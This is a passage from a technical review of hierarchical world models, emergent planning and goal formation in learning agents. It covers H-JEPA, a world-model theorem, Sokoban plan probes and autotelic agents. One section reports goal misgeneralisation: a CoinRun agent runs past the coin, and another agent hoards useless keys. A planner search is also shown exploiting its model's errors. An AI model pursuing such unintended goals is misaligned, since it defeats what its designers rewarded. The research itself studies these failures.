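| Longest trips in unfamiliar mazes | 44% | 83% |

Moving the cup shows why a subgoal helps. The arm first has to go down and grasp the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal image. A planner that always tries to get closer to the image never takes this step. The upper planner can predict that grasping the cup will help reach the goal image later, and the grasp then becomes the lower planner's goal.

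### H-JEPA

A shared latent space has a disadvantage. If it contains every detail that the lower planner needs, the upper planner has to match those details too, even when only the agent's location matters. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, published in October with LeCun as a co-author, gave each level a latent space of its own. Level 1 encodes an observation as z_t^(1). Each higher level encodes every second state from the level below,

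z_t^(ℓ) = E^(ℓ)(z_{2t}^(ℓ−1))

and combines the two actions in between into a macro-action. One step at level 1 covers five steps in the environment, so a step covers 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4.

Each level also has a predictor, F^(ℓ), which estimates the next state from earlier states and actions. Its loss is

L^(ℓ) = average of ‖F^(ℓ)(past states, past actions) − z_{t+1}^(ℓ)‖² + λ SIGReg(Z^(ℓ))

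where Z^(ℓ) is a batch of encoded states. The prediction term alone has a useless solution, which is to encode every observation as the same point and predict it perfectly. The SIGReg term prevents this by pushing the encoded states towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions. All levels train together. The encoders learn from the prediction errors as well, so a level can lower its loss either by predicting better or by dropping whatever it can't predict.

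Planning starts at the top level, L. The agent encodes the goal image at that level as g^(L) and searches for the H macro-actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H^(L) − g^(L)‖²

where ẑ_H^(L) is the state it predicts after H steps. The first predicted state on this route, ẑ_1^(L), becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level searches for two actions of its own and uses the upper encoder to compare the result with the subgoal:

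‖E^(L)(ẑ_2^(L−1)) − ẑ_1^(L)‖²

The same process repeats until level 1 produces actions that the robot can carry out. The agent then takes ten steps, looks again and makes a new plan.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions with one to four levels and tested each on the same 50 tasks per environment. In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze that the agent sees from above. In FourRoom, a dot moves between rooms while a second dot wanders as a distraction. The other two environments are cube lifting and Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

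| Environment | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 45.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |

In the maze, the three-level planner also used less computation than the single-level one. To find out how much the separate latent spaces contributed, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the April planner with the same data and level-1 design but one latent space for all levels. This version also beat the single-level model in every environment, so predicting at several time scales helps even without separate latent spaces. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the shared-space version in AntMaze and somewhat more often with the cube. The two performed about equally in FourRoom and Push-T.

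In another test, the agent planned with level 1 alone but measured its distance from the goal in an upper level's latent space. In AntMaze, this gave 31.3% success with the two-level model, not far below the full planner's 39.3%. With the three-level model, the best such measure gave 22.0%, compared with 73.3% for the full planner. A more abstract measure of distance can therefore be useful without any subgoals, but it doesn't account for the full three-level planner's result.

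### What the upper levels leave out

The model's upper levels drop some details without any instruction about which ones are unimportant. In AntMaze, they gradually lose information about the robot's legs but still record its position. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training small networks to recover each quantity from the latent states. In FourRoom, the upper levels keep the agent's position but lose that of the distracting dot, which is hard to predict far ahead because it teleports at random about every 35 steps.

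This abstraction appeared only where fast and slow changes were well separated. In AntMaze, FourRoom and a humanoid environment, the fastest-changing part of the state varied 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest. In Push-T, the cube task and a set of real robot videos, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 kept nearly everything. This is only a correlation across six environments, and fast but regular movement may still be predictable. Extra levels also helped in the cube task, where this abstraction did not appear, so subgoals can help without it.

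In the six-state world, an upper level would drop the pictures on the screen, but it would not need to merge states 1 to 3 into "left room". The model is given the agent's actions and every move succeeds, so it can predict the exact position any number of steps ahead. A map based on a random walk does separate the rooms, because it averages over moves that the agent hasn't yet chosen.

H-JEPA doesn't specifically place subgoals at the doorway either, because its subgoals come at fixed intervals. If each upper-level step covers two moves, a two-step plan from 1 to 6 can follow the route 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, with its midpoint at 4, or the route 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, with its midpoint at 3. Both routes reach 6, so upper-level planning doesn't favor either side of the doorway. If each step covered three moves, the whole trip would be a single step with no subgoal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training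 upper levels on segments of varying length might give better subgoals.

Prediction alone was a poor guide to what the model should represent in the real robot videos. The room, lighting and objects change from one video to the next but hardly at all within a video, so the easiest way to predict the next latent state is to encode the room and ignore the robot. Without a correction, the planner scored zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding an inverse model to the training. Lintunen and Machado did the same for Wayfarer, where prediction alone had also made the representation encode things outside the agent's control. With the inverse model, a second level made Zhang and colleagues' plans more like those of human operators, although the team only compared the plans with recordings and didn't run them on a robot.

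### Why more levels can fail

Adding a third level more than halved the success rate in Push-T, and adding a fourth reduced it almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the short length of the recorded episodes. A training example must cover at least 61 steps of one episode for the three-level model and 121 for the four-level model, while the average Push-T episode has 125. The three-level model therefore had only 58% as many training examples as the single-level model, and the four-level model had only 14%.

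*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests another cause. The top level jumps 40 steps at a time, so it may miss the brief contacts between the pusher and the block. Li and colleagues retrained the models and tried several kinds of planner, but with four levels, none succeeded in more than 1.2% of Push-T tasks. Nobody has separated the two explanations, which would require longer Push-T recordings with the same 40-step jumps. If Li and colleagues are right, more data won't help, because the useful length of a step depends on the task.

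Their study is also an independent check on the maze result. With H-JEPA's original planner, the retrained three-level models succeeded in 58.7% of AntMaze tasks, lower than the 73.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported but far above their 18% for a single level. Li and colleagues then replaced the slow search for actions with networks that propose 16 or 32 plans at each level, and used the unchanged world model to pick the best. Success rose to 80.7%, and the average time per episode fell from 84 seconds to about 6. The planner can therefore cause some of the failures that seem to come from the world model.

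The search also exploited mistakes in the model. On a set of Push-T segments, the top level predicted that an expert's actions would end at a typical distance of 215 from the goal, in the units of its loss. The search found actions with a predicted distance of 16.9. Yet it succeeded in 42% of trials, compared with 48% for Li and colleagues' proposals, whose predicted distance was 73.7. The difference in success is too small to be significant over 150 trials, but the much shorter predicted distances clearly didn't lead to better results.

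A curious agent could learn from such mistakes by trying the plan and correcting its model when the prediction turned out to be wrong. H-JEPA can't do this, because its training data are fixed before it starts to plan.

The choice of training data matters a great deal. In a separate AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of recording to train a two-level hierarchy. In one, the robot wandered with frequent changes of direction. In the other, it walked purposefully to goals four cells away. The planner succeeded in 67% of tasks when the lower level learned from the wandering and the upper level from the purposeful walks, but in 2% when the data were swapped. The best hierarchy thus needed data resembling both a curious agent's and a goal-seeking agent's, but scripts and a ready-made walking controller had produced both sets.

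H-JEPA provides good evidence about task decomposition but doesn't test curiosity or goal formation. A person supplies the final goal as an image, and the planner derives only the states in between. H-JEPA implements the layered world model and top-down planning from LeCun's blueprint. It uses the distance to the goal image instead of the intrinsic cost, and the researchers, rather than a configurator, choose the data, the number of levels and the task.

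### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

The case for world models would be stronger if every capable agent needed one, but researchers don't agree on what a world model is or what it should predict (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026). In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues define it narrowly as an estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. They prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have such an estimate encoded in its policy, however its designers built or trained it.

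The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach state 4, then return to state 1", or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error of the encoded model is then at most

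|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability.

The proof works by offering the agent bets and observing which ones it takes. Suppose the door in the six-state world sticks, so that the move from 3 to 4 works only 80% of the time. An agent in state 3 has to try the door ten times, returning to 3 after each success. Its first move determines its bet. If it moves to state 1, it achieves its goal if at most k of the ten attempts succeed. If it moves to state 2, more than k must succeed. The chance of at most seven successes is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%, so the best agent goes to state 2 when k is 7 and to state 1 when k is 8. From this switch, an observer can infer that the door works about eight times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from behaviour alone.

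An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but a longer series of attempts narrows the range of error. For the sticking door, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 50 subgoals must encode the probability to within 0.085. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must be about equally accurate if its goals can have up to 500 subgoals. Agents therefore need accurate knowledge for long tasks even if they usually fail, although the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events.

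The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that this need disappears for agents that care only about the next step. To open the door as soon as possible, an agent in state 3 needs to know only that moving towards 4 is its best chance, whether that chance is 80% or 30%. Even a perfect agent of this kind may therefore reveal nothing about the probabilities.

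In an experiment, models were recovered from agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered models still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem describes what a capable agent has learned, not how it learned it, so it doesn't imply curiosity. The agents in the experiment acquired their world models from random movement, with no intrinsic reward. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state. This rules out the situation in which the six-state agent benefits most from curiosity, because the sign would be useless if the agent could always see where the prize was.

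The theorem doesn't imply hierarchy either, because whoever sets the goal also specifies its subgoals. A table that lists the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without dividing any task into parts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't explain goal formation, because the agent receives every goal as an input.

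All capable agents may have a world model, including those that never explore on their own or set their own goals. A world model may therefore underlie curiosity, task decomposition and goal formation, but it does little to explain why a particular agent has these abilities. A single undivided network could still form subgoals internally. Researchers had to look inside networks to establish this, and they found subgoals even in networks trained only to predict the next action.

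## Subgoals and goals that form inside trained networks

Knowing an agent's destination often helps predict its next action. Suppose a network is trained to predict the moves of agents in the six-state world, and each agent makes three trips from state 1 to the same destination, either 5 or 6 with equal probability. Every trip passes through states 3 and 4, so only the last move is uncertain. A network that uses no information from earlier trips has 1 bit of surprise on each trip, or 3 bits in all, while one that stores the first destination has only 1 bit in total. Training a network to predict actions therefore favours an internal record of the agent's destination, even without destination labels.

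The basic case for a shared origin is that designers may not need to build in subgoals, exploration or goals if ordinary training makes them useful.

### Predicting agents that already have goals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tested this idea at Google on sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models. They trained the models on recordings of what expert agents observed and did, minimising

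L(θ) = Σ_t [−ln p_θ(a_t | o₁, …, o_t) − λ ln p_θ(o_{t+1} | o₁, …, o_t)]

The first term penalises poor predictions of the next action, and the second penalises poor predictions of the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or descriptions of the task.

In the first of two environments, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid has to step on coloured squares in a particular order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. The eight colours form four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair counts as a subgoal. The recorded tasks have three subgoals each, while the test task has six, and no two consecutive subgoals in the test task occur in that order in the recordings. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk to coloured areas by controlling its eight joints. Its recorded tasks have three colours and its test task has four, again in an unfamiliar order.

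The researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. In the grid model, the probes identified the current subgoal with 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probes' confidence increased as the recorded agent moved and its destination became clearer.

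A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore changed the activity e at one layer,

e ← e + U e

where U is a controller, a matrix of learned weights. They trained one controller for each subgoal, using labels and leaving the original network unchanged. Switching on the controllers in the right order solved the longer test tasks with a high success rate. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there all the way to the last layer. A layer where a goal is easy to read may thus be a poor place to change it.

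During training, the network only inferred where another agent was going. When it produces actions itself, the same kind of representation can direct them. "This agent is heading for blue" then works much like "go to blue", as long as something maintains that representation.

### Learning when to switch

A second network, which Kobayashi and colleagues call a metacontroller, learned to choose controllers without subgoal labels. At each step, its encoder proposes a code z̃_t, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_t and variance Σ_t. A switch β_t between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to adopt:

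z_t = β_t ⊙ z̃_t + (1 − β_t) ⊙ z_{t−1}

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. A decoder then converts z_t into a controller U_t. The old controller stays in place when β_t is near 0, and a new one replaces it when β_t is near 1. This switch serves the same function as an option's termination condition. In the six-state world, a code for "leave the left room" could last from state 1 to state 4, where a switch would replace it with a code for "go to 6".

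In training, the encoder sees the whole recording, including the future, so it could simply pass along every coming action. The loss discourages this:

L(φ) = Σ_t [−ln p(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, z₁, …, z_t) + α D(N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I))]

The KL divergence penalizes proposals for carrying information about the future, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A proposal drawn from the standard distribution N(0, I) incurs no penalty but carries no such information. When the switch is closed, the proposal has no effect, so it may as well come from N(0, I). The metacontroller can therefore incur the penalty for a useful code once and keep the code for many steps.

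After training, the switch was almost always fully open or fully closed, and it opened almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed. This happened even though the loss has no term that directly penalises frequent switching.

The result depended on freezing the original network. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together with the same loss, the metacontroller switched only once, at the start, for most values of α. In the ant task, this happened even though the original network had already finished training on the recordings. One likely reason is that a network that is still learning can adapt until a single code stands for the whole journey, whereas a frozen network responds best to codes for the subgoals it already represents.

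The learned codes also worked outside the situations they came from, though less reliably. Inserting a code for one colour midway through an ant's walk raised the ant's success rate at reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition between colours that never occurred in the recordings, success rose from 10% to 24%.

### Reinforcement learning inside the network

To solve the test tasks, the agent still has to find the right order of subgoals. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing before that. If it samples one action at a time from the trained sequence model, its chance of success in an episode is on the order of one in a million. If the chance were exactly one in a million, the agent would have a 37% chance of never succeeding in a million episodes.

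Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call internal reinforcement learning. They replace the encoder, which had access to future activity, with a policy π(z_t | e₁, …, e_t) that uses only activity up to the current step. A threshold makes each switch either open or closed, and the policy makes a decision each time the switch opens. The rest of the system stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy. The grid task requires six correct choices among four subgoals, so even with perfectly working controllers, a policy that chose at random would have a one in 4,096 chance of success.

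Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, measured as the median of 30 runs. In the ant task, this is relative to the expert, which itself succeeded only 70% of the time. Every alternative failed within a million episodes:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** rewarded the sequence model's individual actions, using GRPO, a common method for training language models.
- **CompILE**, an earlier hierarchical method, looked for subroutines in the recordings without using a pretrained network's internal activity.
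- **Constant switching** allowed a new code at every step.
- **Joint training** left the original network free to change along with the metacontroller.

The version that switched codes constantly succeeded fairly often at first but couldn't learn from those successes. Holding a code for many steps therefore helped the agent learn which decisions had earned the reward, as well as explore. Nachum and colleagues found a smaller role for temporal structure in their hierarchical agents.

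But the experts already had goals, and their tasks were already divided into parts. In the grid, an algorithm calculated the shortest routes. The ant's expert received the direction of the shortest path at every point and an extra reward for following it. Recovering this structure from behaviour is impressive, but the sequence model didn't create it. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the metacontroller resembles LeCun's configurator, although the reward still determines which sequence of subgoals is worth completing. Language models likewise learn from text written by people with goals, but the experiments were too small to show whether the method would work on them.

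### One goal and no reward

Exploration can emerge with even less help. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one observation of the state it should reach, with no reward, demonstrations or subgoals. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. **Act.** The agent collects experience while its policy always receives the final goal s* as input, however difficult it is.
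2. **Learn what leads where.** As in the curiosity method C-TeC, training matches a representation of the present, φ(s, a), with representations of later states, ψ(s_f). Here the product φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f) measures the match.
3. **Improve the policy.** For many different goals g, the policy learns to choose actions that make φ(s, a) · ψ(g) large, with a bonus for varied actions.

The main part of the objective in the second step is

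log [exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f⁽¹⁾)) / Σ_j exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f⁽ʲ⁾))]

where s_f⁽¹⁾ is a state that really followed and the sum also includes states from other moments. After training, the product φ · ψ measures how much more likely than usual an action makes a later state. In the successor table for the six-state world, moving from 3 to 4 leads to 1.64 expected visits to state 6, compared with 0.79 after moving to 1. The product for state 6 should therefore be higher by ln(1.64/0.79) = 0.73 for the move to 4. But an agent that has never left the left room can't know this, so Liu and colleagues expected their method to explore poorly.

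The new agent explored much better than one that moved at random, both in a spiral maze and on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin and inserting a peg into a hole. The random agent never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The new agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 trials with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

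The agent first learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up and place them. It also did things that didn't obviously help, such as flipping the lid over. Its exploration slowed once it could reach the goal reliably. Agents that practised a range of easier and harder goals chosen by people did considerably worse, as did an established method that received a detailed reward for progress.

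Liu and colleagues didn't know why the method worked. When they replaced the two representations with a single network that received the state, action and goal together, it no longer explored effectively. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, later found an explanation in those representations. They assume that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average representation of the states that follow. Then

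φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)] = (1 − γ) E[Σ_t γ^t ψ(s_t) · ψ(g)]

so the agent behaves as if it received a reward of ψ(s) · ψ(g) in every state. This implicit reward measures how closely a state resembles the goal in the agent's own representation.

At first, all states have similar representations, so they all resemble the goal. The part that the representations share doesn't help distinguish one future from another, and because each representation has a fixed length, training removes that part to make room for differences. States that the agent has visited without reaching the goal therefore stop resembling it, while unvisited states still do. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the states that follow those along the route, so those states come to resemble it more.

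In the six-state world, an agent aiming for state 6 would gradually lose interest in states 1 to 3 and then go through the doorway. This optimism about unfamiliar places resembles that of R-MAX, an older method that assumes every state gives the highest reward until the agent learns otherwise. It differs from seeking information, because the sign would lose its appeal like any other non-goal state, whether or not the agent had learned anything from it.

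Bastankhah and colleagues checked their explanation with a version of the agent that stores a representation of each state in a table instead of using a neural network. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, the representations of frequently visited states became less similar to the goal's before the agent's first successes and more similar afterwards. When they replaced the shared representations with a single number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The agent therefore needed compact representations but not a neural network.

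Their interventions provide causal evidence. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured there, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another route.

The effect of an unreachable goal is less clear. In Liu and colleagues' maze, the agent headed for such a goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a table-based agent an imaginary goal, and it explored one room after another. The difference may come from the neural network or from how the researchers chose the goal.

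These experiments support the idea that exploration and useful skills have a shared origin, since one training procedure produced both without rewarding either. But a person supplied the goal, and the agent had no separate subgoals to use later. The explanation also makes the exploration less surprising, because the agent does have something like an intrinsic reward, although nobody designed it as one.

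### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of plans inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC learns the game through ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate world model, and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) showed that the network holds a plan that influences its moves and improves with further computation. The network sometimes delays an irreversible move and uses the time to improve its plan.

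Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and uses them to choose its actions. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity at that square than when given the puzzle itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

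The network seemed to work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it revised routes that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely. The plan representations appeared during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

To test whether the plans mattered, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They then added the probes' patterns for the long route to the network's activity and counted how often it solved the level by that route. For comparison, they also added patterns from untrained probes.

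| Layer | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Almost any disturbance can sometimes push a network off its usual route, and untrained patterns succeeded surprisingly often in some layers, so the comparison is necessary.

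Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that individual channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, store future moves in particular directions. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Some channels store moves for much later, so the plans for two boxes can cross the same square at different times.

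Learned weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their explanation to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level. They found the same features in four other networks they trained separately.

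The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model. Richens and colleagues' proof left open whether capable agents plan with such models, but this network does. It also divides the work into routes for separate boxes, a form of task decomposition that nobody designed. It didn't have to find its own goal, because the targets are visible on the board and the reward depends on them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that search for food and avoid predators. But Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether ordinary agents learn to plan in every kind of environment.

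### Reading a goal in a language model

It is harder to show that a language model's internal representation of a goal causes its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received a text version of a grid, between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. It performed worse on larger grids and with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect its performance.

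When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually help in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

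The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid.

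A probe identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in words and 66.5% of the time afterwards. But for sequences of five moves or more, the probe was more accurate on activity from before the reasoning. Even then, it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The location of the goal also became harder to decode after reasoning. This could mean that the model had shifted from representing the whole grid to preparing its next move.

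But changing these representations had little effect on the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time, at the positions where their probes had worked, didn't change the moves. Replacing all layers at once did change them, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer, which is close to giving the model a different grid. The representation of the goal may be spread across many layers, or the probes may have found traces that the model doesn't use. The probes show that the model represents the goal's location, but what role this plays in its choices is still unknown.

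### When the learned goal differs from the reward

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but its goal does not.

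The effect is measurable but easy to overlook, because the agent's success rate can look respectable without a baseline for comparison. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. One agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a subgoal can become an end in itself. Their agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues relate this to Singh and colleagues' finding that limited agents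 can do better with a substitute reward. Keys appear more often than opened chests and sooner after the actions that lead to them, so an agent can learn to value them more easily.

This is goal formation in the sense that nobody specified the end, but the network doesn't necessarily represent that end as a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. It occurs when an agent gets a low reward and its actions fit the pursuit of some other reward better than they fit an arbitrary policy. Even within the same CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions learned to favour moving right, while the part that estimated future reward learned to favour a particular location. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their own CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin at all. If so, it could hardly have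 been weighing the coin against the end of the level.

One cause is that training rarely separates the two goals. Suppose the prize in the six-state world is in the right room in 99 of 100 training trials and in state 2 in the other. An agent that always searches the right room finds 99% of the prizes, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can fail in this way when situations that separate the goals are rare enough. It also studies training that minimises the largest regret, or missed reward. The agent that ignores state 2 has an average regret of only 0.01 prizes per trial, but its largest regret is one prize. Training that focuses on the worst case would therefore find the problem, and the paper proves that this approach is robust.

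More varied training also helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner where it had usually found cheese until training varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

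In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, many of them unfamiliar, in 100 mazes per pair.

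The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

If a cross scores 1 more than a ring, the agent should choose the cross 73% of the time. If the ring also scores 1 more than a diamond, the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, this method predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. The training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

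Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent prefers therefore appears to depend on the objects and environment. In the later study, preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about new features.

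Brown and Young explain this with a model that reduces each agent to a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. An agent that has learned to seek red crosses will already approach black crosses, so it earns most of the reward from the start, and further training does little to make it value black. Training on the same two goals in the reverse order can therefore produce different preferences. The model predicted the agents' choices well, including after kinds of training that Brown and Young hadn't used to fit it. This makes goal formation partly predictable, but the goals still come from tasks that people chose. An agent that keeps finding new goals after training also needs a way to propose them and decide which to pursue.

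## How agents choose goals for themselves

An autotelic agent generates and selects its own goals and learns to reach them. The name combines the Greek words for "self" and "end". Such an agent needs a space of possible goals, a rule for choosing among them, a test of success and a goal-conditioned policy. Many also have a way to learn from failed attempts. These parts work in a loop:

1. **Choose.** The agent picks a goal g from its goal space.
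2. **Act.** It follows its policy π(a|s, g) until it reaches g or runs out of time.
3. **Test.** It checks whether it reached g and gives itself a reward of 1 or 0.
4. **Relabel.** If it failed, it stores the attempt a second time, replacing g with something it did reach.
5. **Learn.** It updates the policy from both versions and records its success rate for g, which may affect the next choice.

Relabelling, also known as hindsight experience replay, helps most at the start, when the agent hardly ever reaches a distant goal. Suppose an agent in state 1 of the six-state world has four moves to reach state 6 and goes 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. It fails to reach 6, but relabelling treats the same moves as a successful attempt to reach 4, so the policy learns to move from 3 to 4 when the goal is 4. However, relabelling can also count a chance outcome as a success. If the agent visits the screen in state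 1 and happens to see the third picture, relabelling records a success at "show the third picture", although going there brings up that picture only one time in eight.

### Goals from a fixed list

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent called h-DQN that had much of this loop, but chose from goals its designers had defined. In h-DQN, a meta-controller picks a goal, a controller chooses actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends, and a critic checks for success. The critic rewards the controller, while the meta-controller receives the task's reward and so learns to pick goals that lead to it.

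The first test used a chain of six states in which moving right works only half the time. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it enters the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the far end by then and 0.01 otherwise. Ordinary Q-learning converged to a reward of 0.01. The new agent, which could choose any state as its goal, averaged about 0.13. The most any agent could average is 0.21, because even one that always tries to move right reaches the far end only one time in five.

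In Montezuma's Revenge, the possible goals were objects such as the key, the ladders and the doors. Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom detector to find them on the screen. The controller first practised on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps. Both levels then trained together for another 2 million, after which the agent regularly collected the key and opened a door, scoring about 400 points. An ordinary deep Q-network scored nothing. During the random practice, h-DQN behaved much like a simple autotelic agent. Afterwards, the game's score determined which goals were worth choosing. The agent could never add a goal beyond the objects the detector found, and Kulkarni and colleagues named automatic object discovery as one of the components still missing.

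### Choosing the goal that is improving

An agent without a task reward needs another way to choose. Learning progress can serve here as well as in a curiosity reward, if the agent measures its competence at each goal instead of the accuracy of its predictions:

LP(g) = |recent success rate for g − earlier success rate for g|

Suppose an agent has three goals.

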